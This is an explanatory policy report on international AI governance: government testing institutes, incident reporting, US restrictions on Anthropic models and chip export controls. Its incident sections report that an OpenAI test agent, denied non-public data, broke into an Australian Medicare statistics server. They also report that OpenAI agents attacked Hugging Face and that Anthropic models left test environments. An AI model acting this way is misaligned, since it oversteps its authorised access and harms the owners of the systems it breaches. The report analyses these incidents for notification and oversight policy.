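The United States has most of the leading AI companies but spends much less on testing than Britain. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year. Smaller members can contribute knowledge that richer ones lack. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, and its team scored the Swahili answers. But when only one or two people score a whole language, they cannot check each other's work very well.

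CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running CAISI as acting director. CAISI's name had also changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

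The White House has meanwhile taken more control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might tone down findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, in which case foreign governments would have a better-funded partner but trust its results less.

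CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on individual models by August 2026, and members of Congress asked why. Allies may still get the reports privately, but countries without close ties to Washington have lost a free source of information. CAISI still publishes advice. In October it issued ten practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

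The institutes have some of the same reasons for secrecy as the NSA. In a paper for the network, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for material on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a test with 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the developers kept the data away from AI models so that the results would be reliable. A foreign institute cannot repeat such a test unless the Americans share the questions.

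Companies also have secrets, including how they train models and what safeguards they use. The network has mostly avoided this problem by studying methods instead of judging products. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which of the two models they tested did worse, and Seah and colleagues do not name their models. Anonymity makes joint work easier, but governments cannot use these reports to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to buy.

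Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a company from releasing a model. If their testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and warn other parts of their governments, which may have other powers. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but this power does not cover what a company does inside an American data centre before release.

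### Why common methods may still be worth having

Supporters of the network reply that governments need common measurements before they can agree on anything more ambitious. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and proposes linking it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. She also cites civil aviation, where governments replaced differing national rules with a common framework in 1944 and accidents later became much rarer.

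The aviation example supports common rules more than common tests, because airlines have to follow the rules. But common tests are useful even without binding rules, because if the British and Japanese institutes use the same method, each can rely on the other's results and spend its money on something else. A company can also run one set of tests for several governments. Neither benefit requires anyone to give up an advantage, which helps explain why the network survived a change of American president and the removal of "safety" from its name.

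A later agreement could need these methods. If governments promised to guard any model above a certain level of hacking skill as closely as a military secret, they would have to agree on the test, the settings and the scorer. They would also need a way to catch a developer who made a model look weaker than it was. The network's guidance on bringing out a model's full abilities is a start on that last problem. Testing would not help governments find a model trained in secret.

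Any such agreement would also have to include China. China is outside the network, although the United States has a plan to share test methods with China. The prompts from the second exercise, including the Mandarin ones, are public. A Chinese institute could run them on the same two models without joining the network, and the network's members could then check whether Chinese scorers accept and reject the same answers as their own scorers.

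## What allies were told about AI incidents and which models they could use

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government. Six days before the break-in, the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners, including allied governments, access to its two newest models without a licence. Secure channels and common tests help allies only if they get warnings in time and can use the models they need to defend themselves.

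### The break-in at the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it found a way to make the Medicare statistics portal's server follow its instructions without an account or password. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

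| Australian date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline | 88 |
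| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, but only by counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. Its email sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Services Australia told the ASD, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on the fifth day after the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and Services Australia had worked at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner. Anyone else who found the flaw in those weeks could have used it.

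Australian Prime Minister Albanese told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the 29-day delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and said it had learned to notify people even when it had only some of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had confirmed by then that its agents had reached data in at least five federal and state government websites,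 some of it non-public. Two weeks before the hearing, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had described the agent's contact with three other sites as entirely normal.

The government has set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and whether OpenAI broke the law. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the ASD is helping with a forensic investigation. It also reports that the minister responsible for Services Australia has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome such a duty.

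### Who had to warn Australia

Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn Australia. Officials who briefed the minister on 18 September thought the break-in had no regulatory implications. Australian law requires organisations to assess within 30 days whether a data breach is serious enough to report. That duty falls on the organisation that holds the data and exists to protect personal information, so it would not have covered a foreign company whose agent had read program files.

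The American government does not seem to have been involved either. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, and the ASD got its information from that agency and then from OpenAI. Information Age's account of the events up to 19 September mentions no American agency, although the ASD works with the NSA in the Five Eyes. American officials may not have known about the break-in, since OpenAI had no evident duty to report it to them. In the same month, the United States agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents but announced no rule for telling allies about them.

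The July attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, came to light faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that investigated it, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases and found the Medicare break-in. Australia was therefore warned partly because Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems.

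Anthropic has disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, left test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Smalley reports that the founders of the new House caucus on AI safety cited both companies' incidents as a reason for forming it.

Allied leaders had a chance to discuss a common rule just before the Medicare break-in. The G7 met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the main AI topics there but do not report any agreed procedure. A draft statement seen by Bloomberg promised only to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. Australia is not in the G7 and was not one of the five partner countries that France involved in the talks, so a rule limited to the G7 and those partners would not have helped it.

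### What a notification rule would have to settle

A rule for allies would have to specify what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it contains and who may see it. One possible version looks like this:

| | Possible rule | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer has good reason to think its AI entered someone else's system without permission | OpenAI would have had to report although the impact was low |
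| Deadline | A first notice within 72 hours, then updates | Notice by 15 August instead of 10 September |
| Recipient | A national contact point that staff watch day and night, with a copy to the system's owner | The ASD would have heard at the same time as Services Australia |
| Content | The system, time, method, what the AI read or changed, and what is still unknown | OpenAI could have written before it had all the facts |
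| Secrecy | Officials and defenders may share the notice at once, but publication waits for a repair, up to a fixed limit | Canberra could have announced the break-in soon after taking the portal offline |

This rule would have shortened the delay by 26 days, from 83 to 57. For most of the remaining 57 days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. Developers would therefore also have to be required to monitor their agents during tests and check the records afterwards. This can be expensive. OpenAI says its review of about 50 petabytes of data uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day.

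The trigger is the hardest part to get right. Requiring serious harm would have excluded the Medicare break-in. But if every unauthorised entry counted, there would be many reports, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations around the world, and agencies may not keep up. Australian auditors found that Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The contact point could handle this by asking for a short form in every case and a phone call when the AI has entered a government system or critical infrastructure.

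Companies should probably report incidents directly to the affected country, because originator control could delay the warning if reports went through American intelligence agencies first. The US government would still need a copy, since it could spot a pattern across all 100 cases that Australia could not see in one. Australia could require companies that do business there to report, but an agreement in which each government binds its own developers would also protect smaller allies that have less influence over American firms.

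Penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the break-in because it looked for it, and faced talk of prosecution after reporting it. A law could reduce the temptation not to look by punishing late reports and failures to monitor more severely than the incident itself.

Governments have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. Garrett McDonald, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, wanted OpenAI to commit to publishing nothing about the break-in unless both sides agreed. It makes sense to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but without a time limit, an agency could use the same agreement to hide its failure to notice an intruder.

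### The order against Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was intended for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was intended only for a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" includes organisations not incorporated in the United States and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents. Lutnick made no exception for allies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive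 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering all foreign nationals, including those it employs.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA, which had been testing Mythos, also lost access, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, called the order an embargo, which describes its effect better than its legal form, since Anthropic could have applied for licences.

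Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until American security agencies had strengthened their own defences.

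Anthropic tested the Amazon method and disputed that it was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The method had also produced code for attacking one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write that code. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its results need independent confirmation. Because it named the models, other researchers with the Amazon report can repeat the comparison.

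Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends it questions and gets answers, but never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely in this way is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

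On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

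By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and to notify it quickly of serious ways around their safeguards. It made no such promise to allied governments in the announcement. If another researcher finds a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government should hear about it quickly, but the British and Australian governments may not learn of it until later.

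### How allies reacted

The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption, but an unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option.

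President Emmanuel Macron of France sought a common solution at Évian, leading talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. American officials discussed the idea with the EU but made no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Lutnick lifted the controls two weeks later without announcing any lasting arrangement for allies.

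Kerry expects the damage to outlast the order. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Barack Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries and led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Kerry thinks a ban based on nationality similarly treats allies as adversaries. By his count, about 46 countries are already putting public money into their own AI projects.

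Most allies will find it difficult to do without American AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that openly published Chinese models are an attractive backup for some uses. But he thought no country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider. Australian cybersecurity agencies want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia so that the government gains "access and influence". An ally that distrusts Washington may therefore seek more control over American AI companies instead of giving up their models.

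### Whether allies should have had access

There are serious reasons to restrict access to Mythos. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who stole an approved user's account could use the model for attacks, and each additional foreign partner adds accounts that could be stolen. Users could also train a rival model on Mythos's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using this method, which is called distillation. Officials who believe a model's safeguards have failed may also reasonably prefer to stop access first and settle the details later.

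But the order also took the models away from defenders in the United States and allied countries. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. That month, China's Zhipu AI released a model that could match the latest American ones at finding flaws, according to researchers cited by Politis. American export controls could not keep that model from attackers. Chatham House adds that cutting off foreign testing institutes leaves governments with less evidence and less trust when they must handle an AI emergency together.

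The argument for restriction is weaker for Fable. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could already get the same help from other models on the market. Even if the tests are wrong, access within the United States was also dangerous, since criminals and foreign spies can open accounts there.

Lutnick could have issued a narrower order for Mythos. One of the rules he cited covers military intelligence services in a group of countries that includes China and Russia but not Britain or Australia. Anthropic already knew who its Mythos partners were, and the letter of 26 June shows that the government could approve users by name. The government could have approved allied cyber agencies from the start, provided they met the same security standards as the American organisations.

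A place on that list would still have been insecure, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allied agencies could rely on American models with more confidence if the US government promised to warn them before cutting off access or, in an emergency, to explain the emergency afterwards.

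## Chip export controls and the Pax Silica group

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to Anthropic's models, which customers use over the internet. Since 2022 it has put much more effort into controlling the chips that such models run on. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, and thieves can't copy them as they can model weights. But the United States cannot control the supply alone, because many of the companies that make the chips and chipmaking machines are in allied countries.

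### Few companies and few governments

A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips, and only a handful of companies lead each step in making them:

| Step | Leading companies | Governments that can restrict sales |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
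| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Making leading-edge chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without it, an AI chip is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

Where companies in two countries compete, export controls work only if both governments refuse licences. In 2022, American chip equipment makers feared that Japan's Tokyo Electron would win the Chinese customers they had to give up.

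China has a similar hold on raw materials. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency data that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average world share of about 70%. Chipmakers need some of these minerals, including gallium. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, and within weeks Washington made concessions to get the controls suspended. Allies that join the chip controls risk similar retaliation.

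### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking machines

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. The controls were meant to stop China from both buying advanced chips and making its own, so the United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan.

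ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The standard models can print lines about 13 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide in one exposure, and the newest about 8. Its immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water and can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. A factory can make finer circuits with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but this costs more and produces more defects. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the Americans now wanted it to restrict immersion machines too.

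The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The two allies then imposed controls under their own laws. Japan required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's newer immersion machines from September. Neither measure named China, so both governments could present the controls as their own security policy.

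Washington could also apply American law to foreign products. A machine made in the Netherlands can need an American licence for either of two reasons:

- It contains more than a set share of American parts, normally 25% by value.
- Someone made it using certain American technology, software or equipment. This is the foreign direct product rule. It covers most advanced chips, because nearly every advanced factory uses American machines.

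In October 2023 the bureau lowered the first threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had its own controls on them. The change covered two older ASML models that the Dutch had left off their control list, so the company needed American permission to ship them. The Netherlands added both models to its list in September 2024, which returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government.

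The bureau extended the second route in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* lists two new foreign direct product rules, along with new controls on high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The rule for chipmaking machines exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. An ally could therefore keep control over its own exports by adopting roughly the restrictions Washington wanted.

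### The cost to allied companies and the gaps that remain

The MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment sponsored by Senators Schumer and Ricketts, would require the government to negotiate with allies for 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 more (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If talks had failed by then and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign equipment on its own. Repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories would also need licences, which officials would normally refuse.

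The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government was working to stop the bill. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Congress was adding it to the annual defence bill a week later. France also opposes the MATCH Act.

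ASML has a lot to lose. It made 29.1% of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026, by Zhang's figures. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15%, or almost €5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts total sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. Japanese companies are exposed too. Tokyo Electron made more than 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024.

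The existing controls have gaps. Chinese factories bought heavily before and after the 2023 laws, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 49% in the first half of 2024, partly because ASML was still filling old orders. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, apparently made with immersion machines. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, now have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

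A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have much effect on these two companies. A ban on servicing would work faster, because without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips at a Chinese factory would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Dassen argues that tighter restrictions would make China develop its own equipment faster. He has a commercial reason to say this, but he could be right, because a customer that cannot get its machines repaired has a strong reason to support a domestic supplier. The outcome depends on whether Chinese companies can build a good immersion machine before their ASML machines wear out.

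### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do this

An international export control group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has existed since 1996. Its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. They add items only by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Russia is a member, and after invading Ukraine in 2022 it had little reason to help keep a technology from China, its partner.

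The need for consensus is one of several obstacles to controlling chips through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agree on a list of controlled items, but each decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale. Taiwan and Israel are not members, nor are Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where many AI chips go. The group's predecessor, CoCom, which coordinated Western controls on the Soviet bloc until 1994, was stronger because any member could veto another's sale of a controlled item. Western governments gave up that veto when they founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia.

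A private understanding among three governments was quicker and did not need Russia's approval. But without a published text, other countries could not see what they would have to do to join, and parliaments could not check whether each government kept its promises. There was also no common body to settle disputes about particular machines.

The Dutch government prefers voluntary cooperation among many countries and decides on exports case by case. It fears that the MATCH Act's deadline would damage trust in groups such as Wassenaar. That worry is reasonable, but Wassenaar is not a workable alternative for controlling chipmaking machines, because Russia can block an agreement there. A published agreement among the countries that make the equipment would avoid both the loss of trust and the Russian veto, provided the United States accepted that the Dutch could sometimes outvote it.

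### American rules since 2025

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits, while most other countries, including EU members such as Poland, would have faced caps. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was then unclear which parts still applied. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

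In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The licensed sales were still tiny in the second quarter of 2026. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers will have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips if they can buy American ones. Opponents reply that China will support Huawei anyway and that every H200 adds to the compute of Chinese AI companies. Supporters would have a point if Chinese orders for Huawei's chips fell as H200 sales rose, but if both rose, the sales would just be adding to China's supply.

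Enforcement has also been weak. Some advanced chips have reached China through third countries, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any. In June 2026 Lutnick told ASML that Washington feared one of the company's best machines was in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

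On 15 November, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against such rentals. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November. It regulates chip shipments rather than the rentals themselves. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

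The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, as does the H200. Roughly 750 of either chip reach the limit.

At 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk. The limit would therefore make it hard for a Chinese company to train a new frontier model on rented chips without a licence. It would not stop anyone from using a finished model for cyberattacks, because that can require far fewer chips.

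Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are, and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, officials will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This makes it risky for a supplier not to ask, but a customer could still hide behind a shell company. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them. Unconnected sites below the limit are harder to use for training, but each could run copies of a finished model.

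Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computers that only recommend products or videos to users are exempt if the operator files a report. An operator could claim this exemption and use the chips for something else, so the exemption's value depends on inspections.

Host countries could make the rule easier to enforce. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could compare those figures with suppliers' records and look for missing chips, or for chips that used far more power than their owner's declared business would need.

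### What changes in American policy cost allies

The November rule also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the transaction involves only approved organisations. Two kinds of status make it easier for chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured. Israeli designers cannot get one of them, and Holland & Knight expects those without the other to "immediately experience disruption".

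On the day the bureau released the rule, Singapore, Israel and the Emirates signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains. Washington has a reason to treat Singapore differently from Britain if more chips are smuggled through Singapore. But a company in Singapore now needs a licence that a nearby American-owned competitor does not, even if both serve the same customers.

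The Dutch government accepted lower sales of ASML's chipmaking machines because Washington said that China must not make advanced AI chips. Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell finished advanced AI chips to China, an inconsistency that critics of the MATCH Act point to. One answer is that a country that buys chips still depends on its supplier, while one that buys the machines can make its own. But the United States gets the revenue from the chips, and the Netherlands bears much of the cost of withholding the machines.

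In 2025, American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner, would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid new American restrictions. The restrictions came on 29 September, and the next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing poor management and the risk of losing technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. In November, Trump suspended the American restrictions as part of a truce with Xi. This left the Dutch still in a dispute over Nexperia, and they suspended their own order nine days later.

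An ally that restricts sales to China cannot always reverse the effects, because Chinese customers that have switched suppliers may not come back even if Washington lifts its controls. Allies therefore have good reason to ask for advance notice before joining future restrictions, and for a promise that Washington will not sell China an equivalent product. Such a promise is hard to get because the American president would lose some freedom to bargain with Xi.

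### Pax Silica from seven signatories to 26

Pax Silica gives the United States a regular place to discuss these matters with allies. The State Department held the group's first summit in Washington in December 2025. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій* in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

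The signatories promised to encourage partnerships throughout the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data networks and frontier models. They also promised to reduce excessive dependence on other countries and resist unfair trade practices. The declaration does not name China or list goods that members must restrict.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who founded the group, argued that the G7 and the G20 were not suited to building networks for innovation in AI. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that he also wanted an alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact and its emphasis on "digital sovereignty". He believes this idea can lead governments to spend money on inefficient copies of what already exists.

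The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. At the summit that opened two days later, 35 signatories, including companies, endorsed a statement on making the most of AI and keeping regulation favourable to innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). By November the founding declaration had 26 signatories, The Standard reports.

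infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* called the EU's decision to join a form of vassalage, since European leaders had promised to depend less on the United States. But the EU gave up no legal power by signing. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, even lobbied against the MATCH Act during the same visit to Washington in which he announced that the Netherlands was joining. European governments may have joined mainly to influence decisions that affect them whether or not they join.

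### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed a second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed the full text, which states that economic security is fundamental to national security and describes two things the signatories will protect together.

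The first is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains. A technology counts as sensitive if stealing, smuggling or otherwise obtaining it would give "hostile actors" a significant edge in warfare or spying, or too much economic power over the signatories. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could put the signatories' security at significant risk. The text does not mention model weights, though they seem to count as software.

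The second is critical infrastructure, meaning the ports, transport, energy and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on, and the digital platforms that run them. The signatories are concerned about hostile control and data leaks as well as physical damage. For example, a foreign company that runs a port could disrupt a shipment of chips or learn where it is going.

The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

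1. rules that favour innovation
2. the use of AI in important parts of the economy
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
5. the security and resilience of AI.

Officials discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but also reports questions about how the United States would finance and monitor them.

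Like the founding declaration, this one is a political commitment. The signatories share an understanding of what needs protection and support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies". No signatory has to refuse a particular sale, admit inspectors or accept a penalty. If Singapore let a shipment of chips go on to China, the other signatories could cite the declaration in a complaint, while the Commerce Department could use the American rule of November to cut off the chips.

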